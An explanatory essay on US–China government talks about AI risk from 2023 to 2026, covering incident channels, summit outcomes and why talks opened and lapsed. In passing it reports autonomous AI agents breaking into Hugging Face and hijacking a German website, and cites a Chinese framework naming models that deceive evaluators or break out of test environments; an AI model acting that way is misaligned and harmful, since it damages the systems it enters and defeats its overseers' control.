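# When rival states open talks on AI risk: shared danger, trade, third countries and chips

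## What counts as an AI safety dialogue between rival states

An AI safety dialogue is a set of talks between governments about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), such as accidents, criminal misuse, loss of human control over a system, or military use. Talks count whether or not they end in an agreement. The main case is the United States and China, which lead the world in AI investment, research, development and deployment, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Each government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security and economic strength, but their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks. No further round followed, and in 2026 the two presidents agreed to resume talks.

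The two governments were rivals throughout the period, so rivalry alone cannot explain why they talked at some times and not at others. A general awareness of danger cannot explain it either, since both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks, six months before the Geneva talks. Something that changed must explain the timing, and the candidates are how urgent the shared danger looked, which side was ahead, domestic politics, what talks would reveal to the other side, trade between the two, ties to third countries, and dependence on each other's chips and minerals. The question is which of these factors lead governments to start talks and continue them. Whether talks make AI safer is a separate question, because two governments could meet for years without changing how any laboratory tests a model.

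### Four outcomes under one name

In news reports, "AI talks" can mean at least four things: an agreement to talk, a series of meetings, an incident channel, or a limit that both governments accept. The Chinese government separated some of these in its official list of results from Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to Washington, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). One item on the list covers the founding of a dialogue and the date of the next exchange (November 2026), and a separate sentence in that item covers a communication channel for AI incidents.

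Agreeing to talk is the easiest of the four. Two presidents can do it in a sentence at a summit, and either can later drop the matter with little consequence. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to talks in Beijing in May 2026, but in late July officials had still not settled the dates, participants or agenda for a first meeting in September, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). The wording of a summit agreement can also hide a disagreement. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared what the two governments published after Beijing and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. They even use different names for the talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. An announcement is therefore weak evidence of intent. It is rarely what political scientists call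 a costly signal, meaning an action too burdensome for a state to take if it did not mean it.

Even when both presidents are willing, meeting repeatedly takes staff, an agenda agreed beforehand, and enough political cover to continue when the wider relationship sours. Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, described the Biden administration's one attempt as "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared and the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. Hass also drew on seven years of unofficial meetings with Chinese experts to argue that progress comes suddenly, after several rounds that seem to yield nothing. If he is right, a government that judges the talks by their first round will tend to give up too early.

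An incident channel is an agreed line that governments use to warn or question each other about a serious AI event. In the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gave a reason to have one. If AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he said, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel also needs rules that a meeting does not. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the work.

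The threshold for an "incident" is hard to define. Stephen Wu, an investor whose comments The Straits Times also carried, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion with AI tools or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Information that reassures a rival may also help it compete or attack, which is the transparency–security trade-off.

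A communication channel can go unused even after it is set up. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts over it remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post. If a government can cut a hotline to show displeasure, the hotline is most likely to fail in the kind of crisis it was set up for.

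Accepting a limit is a further step, because a government gives up something it might want to do. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Until a text defines the forbidden act and there is some way to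 check compliance, it seems safer to class both announcements as agreements to keep talking.

States do not have to reach these four outcomes in a fixed order. In 2024 the two governments reached an understanding that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons, after a single round of official AI talks and with no incident channel in place. The same conditions also do not favour all four outcomes. Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States could hold talks because it was "in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Chan likewise thought that Trump's confidence gave him more leeway to approve discussions, but called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A lead may well make talks feel safe while also making limits look like a concession to the side that is behind.

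Distrust makes limits hard to accept, because neither side believes the other will comply, but it is also a large part of the reason for wanting a hotline. Two governments that believed each other's assurances would have less need of one. Similarly, a trade truce gives officials an occasion to meet but does not create a law on incident reporting. A finding that some condition "helps dialogue" is therefore of little use unless we know which of the four outcomes it helped.

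### Talks, ties and third parties

In official talks, or track 1, serving officials speak for their governments, as when Bessent leads an American delegation. In unofficial talks, or track 2, scientists, former officials or company staff meet without binding anyone, as in the seven-year series between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Diplomats call unofficial talks track 1.5 if serving officials attend in a private capacity. R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Brookings series, said that its value lies partly in deniability, since experts can try out ideas and governments can adopt some or disown them all. An AI safety dialogue is by definition between governments, so unofficial talks don't count as one, though they may prepare for one or fill the gap when there is none.

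A direct tie joins two rivals. For example, China has undertaken to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. An indirect tie runs through a third country that has links with both. Malaysia is an example, because it has data centres with American chips, and Chinese companies can rent computing power in such places. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Export controls are rules like these, which forbid the sale of particular goods abroad or require a licence for it.

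Third countries also take part in diplomacy, but their role is easy to overrate. A mediator helps two other parties reach agreement by carrying messages, proposing terms or applying pressure. Algerian diplomats did this in 1980 and 1981, carrying proposals between Washington and Tehran until the two settled the release of American hostages. A host provides the place. France hosted American and Chinese negotiators for two days in Paris in March 2026, as a photograph in Semafor's *US sends mixed messages over China summit* (2026) shows. It would have been a mediator only if French officials had also worked on the terms.

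Two states are economically interdependent when breaking off trade or investment would hurt both. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and exporters on both sides would lose if the agreement collapsed. Interdependence depends on how much each state would lose after finding whatever substitutes it could, so a large volume of trade alone does not make two states interdependent.

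Interdependence is asymmetric when one side would lose more from ending it. If a country buys nearly all of a mineral from a rival that could sell it elsewhere, the buyer is more exposed. A stage of production with only a few suppliers is a chokepoint, and a state with power over it can cut others off. This advantage may not last. Trump said in November that if American companies did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own.

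Issue linkage means making progress on one subject depend on another. In March 2026 Trump tied his planned visit to China to Beijing's help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that the war with Iran had closed. Bessent then denied the connection and said that any delay would be a matter of logistics. The same government had asserted the linkage and then withdrawn it, which shows how hard linkage is to establish from outside. Two subjects can also share a meeting without being linked. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September during their trade consultations. The official Chinese list of results puts the AI dialogue between counter-narcotics work and an unrelated lease of giant pandas. Showing that the dialogue depended on tariffs would require evidence that a negotiator had withheld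 one to obtain the other.

### What could count as evidence

Talks between the United States and China started in 2024, lapsed, and started again in 2026. These three periods are too few to distinguish among the possible combinations of the seven candidate conditions, which number 128 even if each condition is treated as simply present or absent. Refusals are also less well documented than openings, because governments seldom publicise offers they declined or never made. Their public accounts are also selective. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observed that neither government's account of the May summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

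Even the date a dialogue opened can be disputed, and the choice of date affects which events could have caused it. The presidents agreed to talk in May 2026, the teams met in September, and the presidents formally founded the dialogue a few days later. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack came too late to have caused the May agreement, but it may have helped lead to the September meeting.

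Claims about who was ahead also need care, because each side's explanation for the talks flatters that side. Asia Times (2026) reported that, contrary to Bessent's explanation, Chinese state media and commentators held that Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in Shanghai in July. Those partnerships came too late to explain why Washington would have sought talks in May, though the fear could be older.

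Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 government and company documents from the two countries in April 2024 and coded each passage for the risks it mentioned. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This is good evidence that the two sides had something to discuss, but it cannot explain when the talks began or lapsed, because the overlap existed before Geneva and there is no sign that it vanished when the talks lapsed.

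During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations, so deep rivalry does not rule out cooperation on a technology at the centre of it. But the two superpowers traded little with each other, so their case can show what shared danger achieves without much commerce, but almost nothing about what commerce adds. Governments also controlled the nuclear weapons, whereas Edelman stresses that no state has a monopoly on AI, which private companies largely developed, so officials who negotiate about it must first find out what their own companies are doing.

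Statistical studies provide numbers that history cannot, but the outcomes they measure are not AI safety dialogues. A typical study uses thousands of observations, each covering one pair of states in one year, to test whether pairs with more trade or more shared partners fought less, accepted mediators more often or signed more treaties. Two states can avoid war without speaking, and signing a treaty is closer to accepting limits than to agreeing to talk. Most pairs in the data are not great-power rivals either, so an average over all pairs may not hold for the few that are. Friendly states also tend both to trade and to sign treaties, so friendship may explain both, and it is hard to rule this out.

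It is especially hard to tell what helped the AI talks in the autumn of 2026, because several possible causes coincided. Washington and Beijing had extended their trade truce to January 2027 and set up a Board of Trade. AI agents built by an American company had recently broken into websites, and Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. The two presidents were also meeting for the third time in a year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, described their displays of warmth. Any of these could have helped the AI talks, and some probably helped others, since a trade truce makes summits easier to hold and a summit gives leaders a reason to announce something. An observer may credit the truce with the dialogue when both happened because the two presidents wanted them.

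New export controls do not always drive AI risk off the agenda. The new American chip controls took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Xi used that meeting to call for joint work against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). One pair of states is not enough to establish how much such controls reduce the chance of talks, or of a second and third round.

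## How the United States and China opened, dropped and reopened AI talks, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China held only two publicly known official meetings on AI below the level of president between late 2023 and late November 2026, in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and in New York on 20 September 2026. The New York meeting also had a full agenda on trade. A third meeting was due in November 2026. Most of the other steps came from the presidents, who dealt with AI at five summits in those three years.

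### San Francisco, Geneva and Lima, 2023 to 2024

On 15 November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made the first commitment to hold talks between their governments on the risks of advanced AI. They met outside San Francisco during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House account of the meeting gave no date, agenda or lead agency for the talks, and officials took six months to arrange the first round.

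The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania described that round in a WeChat post, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, translated. Yang Tao, the regional diplomat who headed the department, led the Chinese side. Two technology officials led the American side: Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology on the White House National Security Council. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The US Commerce Department also took part.

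According to the Chinese account, each side explained how it saw the risks of AI, what rules it had made, and what it was doing to help AI support economic and social development. The Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules and protested against American AI restrictions on China. The next day, Adrienne Watson, the US National Security Council's spokesperson, called the discussion candid and constructive, and said that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

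Each government published a complaint about the other, and they issued no joint statement. But they agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and according to the Chinese account, both sides reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Geopolitechs described the result as very limited consensus, with no agreement or material outcome. The Chinese ministry called the event the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which suggests it expected a second.

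Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, and agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands. The White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting, and *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz about the later military understanding, also recalls it. The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its wording does not stop either military from using AI to detect an attack or suggest targets, and the presidents announced no way of checking compliance. Neither government had mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the Geneva talks, so it is unclear whether officials there helped prepare the statement or whether it came from other contacts.

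### The gap after Geneva

The Geneva and New York meetings were just over 28 months apart, and Biden was president for the first eight. The first round had taken six months to arrange, so eight months without a second was not very long, and it is hard to say when the pause became a lapse. Neither government seems to have formally ended the dialogue, but no official AI meeting is on record for 2025.

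The two governments kept meeting on other matters in 2025. Their trade officials negotiated in several cities, including Kuala Lumpur in October, and Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, later that month. These meetings did not lead to an AI dialogue. The public record does not show whether one side proposed a second round of AI talks that year and the other declined, or whether neither proposed one.

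### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but little is public about the terms. In November, The Straits Times reported that the May and September summits had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, but it did not say what the presidents settled at each.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met on Sunday 20 September at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also attended. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and AI, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which China Daily republished, gives the AI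 discussion only one short sentence at the end, after a paragraph on economic and trade issues.

The Chinese Commerce Ministry gave more detail four days later. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said that He Lifeng and Bessent, the lead officials for their countries, had held their first dialogue on AI under the bilateral trade consultation mechanism. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported his remarks in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The mechanism is the series of trade negotiations between the two governments, and the New York talks were the eighth round. The teams also discussed reciprocal tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade arrangement they had made in Kuala Lumpur. He Yadong added that China would stay in close contact with the United States through the same mechanism to follow up on the talks.

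Since the 2024 talks in Geneva, the lead had passed from a foreign ministry department head to a vice-premier on the Chinese side, and from the State Department and the National Security Council to the Treasury on the American side. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China as a whole.

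The Chinese spokesman called the New York meeting the "first" rather than the second round of the Geneva dialogue, and in November Bessent also spoke of a "new dialogue". The two governments reopened AI talks in 2026 but set up a different forum for them, so New York can be counted as either the second American–Chinese AI meeting or the first of a new series.

American officials came to New York with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as threats to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent concentrated on creating that system, as Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

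### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

Xi was at the White House on 24 September for a state visit. Late the next night, the White House published a fact sheet on the results. The fact sheet agrees with the Chinese list on most of the substance.

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of artificial intelligence, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept "AI" in its own text, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so the change probably isn't meant to exclude ordinary AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so officials could argue over whether a text on "SI incidents" covers an incident involving an ordinary system.

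In both texts, the governments will exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, but neither commits to deciding anything. This scope is narrower than that of the Geneva talks, where the Chinese account listed global governance among the topics. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American position on global governance in a post that Stan quotes: "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

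The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government scheduled it for November, so a meeting in October would have fit only the American timing. Both governments called this the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first, even though the presidents founded the dialogue several days after those talks.

Both texts also include the incident channel. The White House described it as a bilateral line for SI incidents, and the Chinese version refers to AI-related incidents. According to Stan, the fact sheet does not define an incident, so the published American text omits the national security test that American officials had proposed in New York. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kind of notification each government would give the other.

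The two governments presented the result differently. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which republished a Straits Times report.

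### What Washington planned for November

Bessent set out an agenda on 10 November in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit. He said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Americans also expected to compare methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology.

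This was more specific than anything in the September texts, but it was an American expectation. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary had not listed these areas of work. The two governments may well share an interest in model testing, but Bessent's speech is not evidence that Beijing had agreed to put it on the agenda.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also has him saying in the speech that the two countries "are establishing" a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents. The White House had announced this channel seven weeks earlier, so officials were still setting it up.

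### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. There, Xi called for joint work on AI risks, including keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

The claim of a military understanding comes from Bessent, who called it one of the main achievements of the trip in a CNBC interview on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In that interview he described it in three ways:

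- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These three commitments differ in scope. The first would cover every military decision made with AI. The other two cover only major actions, and the last covers only the moment of launch. If a commander approved an offensive and drones then chose and struck individual targets with no further human decision, that would seem to break the first version but could satisfy the third. Centrum.cz asked whether approving an entire operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The governments have also not settled which operations count as major, as Udinmwen observed.

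Centrum.cz reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting named no limits on military systems, and VOA noted that no other written statement contained the agreement either. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that *The Epoch Times* asked the White House for more information about the agreement and had received no answer by publication.

Bessent travelled with Trump, so he was in a position to know what the presidents said, and Xi's public words about human control are at least compatible with his account. But China has not published any confirmation of the military part, so it is safest to describe this as an oral understanding reported by one side. It covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented, because the White House put the 2024 commitment in writing.

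That week, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, Frudd reported. At the APEC summit, he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two statements are consistent if Trump accepts rules agreed with Xi but rejects rules made by an international body, which is close to the position Kratsios had taken in September. Trump has not said what the rules with Xi would contain.

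After meeting Xi, Trump held a three-way meeting with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. It ended with calls for world peace and fewer nuclear weapons, according to a headline in The Straits Times. It is unclear whether the three leaders discussed AI. Bessent attributed the military understanding to Trump and Xi alone, so there is no basis for treating Russia as a party to it.

### The November exchange, the channel and Miami

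No known record shows that the exchange promised for November took place, and there is no published list of actual or planned attendees.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives 27 November as the date of the talks and says both sides had formally confirmed it. It also says the teams had met in person and online to work out the agenda and participants, again within the trade consultation mechanism. But UDN names no official as the source for the date, and no second report confirms it. The governments had not announced a date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes.

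Two reports suggest that the Shenzhen summit was not itself the November exchange. UDN describes a separate meeting. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the talks should cover next, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November in a photo caption on 24 November, five days after the summit. The caption is weak evidence, since an editor may have repeated the September announcement. If the White House wanted to claim that the deadline had been met, it might still count the summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue.

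Officials may have met even though no report of a meeting has appeared. The two countries' new Board of Trade first met, by video, on 13 November, and The Straits Times cites the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement about it on 19 November. If the ministry took as long to announce an AI meeting held on 27 November, the announcement would come in December. Until either government publishes an account, the November exchange should count as promised, not as held or cancelled.

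There is also no evidence that the incident channel works. The two governments have agreed to build it, but there are no known reports of either side opening, testing or using it. According to EconoTimes, public statements as of 17 November still had not identified who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what a government should do after receiving one. The governments may have settled some of these details privately.

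Trump and Xi may meet again in December 2026 at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. The Straits Times described the meeting as expected. There is no known announcement that the two will discuss AI there. Stan reported that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. This makes a broad G20 agreement on AI unlikely, but the two presidents could still discuss it separately.

| Date | Level | Place | Lead ministry or office | Result on AI |
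|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Presidents | Near San Francisco | Presidents; no ministry named for the talks | Agreement to hold government talks on AI risks |
| 14 May 2024 | Senior officials | Geneva | Chinese Foreign Ministry; US State Department and National Security Council | Exchange of views; separate accounts and no joint result |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents | Lima | Presidents | Statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
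| 2025 | None on record | None | None | No official AI meeting on record |
| May 2026 | Presidents | Beijing | Presidents | Agreement to hold talks; dates and agenda still open in July |
| 20 September 2026 | Vice-premier and treasury secretary | New York | Vice-Premier He Lifeng; US Treasury, within the trade consultations | First AI discussion in the new forum; American proposal for an incident alert system |
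| 24–25 September 2026 | Presidents | Washington | Presidents | Dialogue founded; incident channel agreed; next exchange due in November |
| 19 November 2026 | Presidents | Shenzhen | Presidents; Bessent gave the American account | Oral understanding on human involvement in military decisions, reported by Bessent |
| 27 November 2026 (one unattributed report) | Officials | Not announced | Trade consultation mechanism, according to the same report | No record found that the meeting took place |
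| December 2026 (expected) | Presidents | Miami | Not announced | No announcement on bilateral AI talks found |

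## Why governments decide to talk: shared danger, relative position and domestic politics

Officials and analysts mostly attribute the American–Chinese AI talks of 2024 and 2026 to how dangerous AI looked, which country was ahead, or what domestic politics allowed leaders to do. A condition can explain the timing only if it was weaker or missing in 2025, when the two governments held no known AI talks.

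### Shared danger, from Cuba to rogue AI agents

The standard example of fear leading to dialogue is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Moscow agreed to remove them. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained through letters that took hours to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev broadcast his final answer on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals, and in August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground.

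McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, attributes both agreements to the crisis. He ran policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the crisis, and that the crisis gave leaders on both sides a visceral sense of responsibility. This is a slight overstatement, since both countries had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica. But they had agreed on nothing to help them manage a crisis.

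The Cuban missile crisis directly threatened both the American and Soviet governments, and their leaders struggled to exchange letters during it, a problem with a simple technical fix. Diplomats and writers had suggested a direct line before 1962, but the crisis gave the two leaders a reason to adopt one.

The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 cannot have prompted the American–Chinese talks, because it came two months after the presidents had agreed to talk. Other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents, but Reuters did not reveal this until early September (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, Reuters in The Korea Times, 2026). Unless officials knew about the German case privately, it could not have influenced the Beijing summit either.

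In May, officials were worried about Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had released to only a few users. It had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the US Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks repair theirs, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. A week before the summit, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called Mythos a signal that it was time for a new government dialogue. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy institute in Beijing, also cited Mythos as an example of risks that had become a global issue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

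During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would work out a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. His words and the timing are fairly good evidence that fear of Mythos helped to reopen the talks. But this was fear of what someone might do with a new capability, whereas the two leaders in 1962 had been through the danger themselves.

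The summer incidents may still have changed what the two sides talked about. By early September, American officials wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. One of Reuters' sources said they had also suggested that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. On 16 September Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). After the New York meeting he named "uncontrollable agents" as a possible leading danger alongside non-state actors, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He had not mentioned such agents when he described the protocol in May.

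Bessent did mention Hugging Face in that September interview, but to make a point about liability. He said that the attack was the responsibility of OpenAI's management and that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". No American or Chinese official is known to have given the incidents as the reason for the talks. The incidents most likely widened an existing agenda.

Even the incident channel was, like the hotline, an idea specialists had before events made it look urgent. On 12 May Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack.

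The Hugging Face attack probably also had a weaker effect because, unlike the Cuban missile crisis, it did not set the two governments against each other, and because Beijing could see it as good publicity for Chinese models as well as a warning about AI agents. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them for defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

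Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, described a similar choice in a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). If Beijing took safety seriously, he said, it would treat the alarm among American AI companies as a warning for its own companies, which he estimated were only a few months behind. If it thought mainly about competition, it might let the Americans argue among themselves while Chinese companies sold their models around the world. Beijing would find it much harder to stand aside in this way after an incident that it first mistook for an American attack.

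### Who is ahead, and by how much

A country in the lead may fear that talks will slow it down. If both sides accept the same pause, the country behind can use the time to catch up, especially if it cheats. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, acknowledges the related worry that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and says Beijing's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal calls for vigilance. It still favours talks because they let the United States say firmly how it would respond to particular acts, which can strengthen deterrence.

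The follower has the opposite fear, that equal limits would keep it in second place. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and blame the Soviet Union's concessions for weakening it. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Xi Jinping said in July that AI must stay under human control, but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", the justification Washington gives for its export controls.

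Both fears are more about limits on AI than about the talks themselves. Donald Trump made much the same distinction in May, when Fox News asked him about guardrails. He said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to impose while the two countries were competing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* published the exchange. Bessent went further, saying he did not think there would be any AI discussions with China if China were ahead.

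That claim cannot explain the timing. By most accounts the United States was also ahead in 2024 and 2025, so the talks opened, lapsed and reopened under an American lead. The United States also had controls on AI chips in 2024, and Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to complain about them. This undercuts the argument in a Townhall column (2026) that the Geneva round failed because the Americans had "no leverage".

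China's position had changed more. Center said that China now had several capable models, which gave it "a sense of confidence". Near-parity can help bring about talks because a government with strong models of its own has dangers to manage at home and less reason to suspect that a discussion of risk is meant to keep it out of the field.

Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, makes the fullest case that 2026 was a better time for talks than 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, he writes that at the 2024 talks in Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in technical detail, while the Chinese wanted to lift export controls. By 2026 Chinese institutions had begun to invest in safety. Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder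 of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer also expects Chinese models to soon match the best American ones at hacking, which would give Beijing the same problem to solve as Washington.

Chinese researchers seem to have done more on AI safety than Chinese companies. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. It also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any model release over the past year. The Chinese government's cybersecurity standards committee has issued a framework, as guidance only, that names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

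McGuire, writing a few days before Singer, doubted that the government had changed its position at all. He put China eight months behind the United States and thought that Beijing cared more about closing this gap than about terrorists with dangerous models. He argued that Beijing would not accept meaningful constraints, or keep to them, as long as it believed it could catch up. Near-parity can therefore make agreement harder, because a rival that is close behind has the most to lose by stopping.

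McGuire and Singer both blame the Geneva failure on mismatched aims, see a real shared interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, and want a narrow agenda that leaves out chip controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials did keep the controls out of the New York talks. The two analysts disagree about whether new concern among Chinese researchers will change what the leadership wants. The agreements of September 2026 do not settle this, because McGuire doubted that Beijing would accept limits and nobody has yet asked it to accept any. A session in which Chinese and American experts compared their methods for testing models would support Singer's view.

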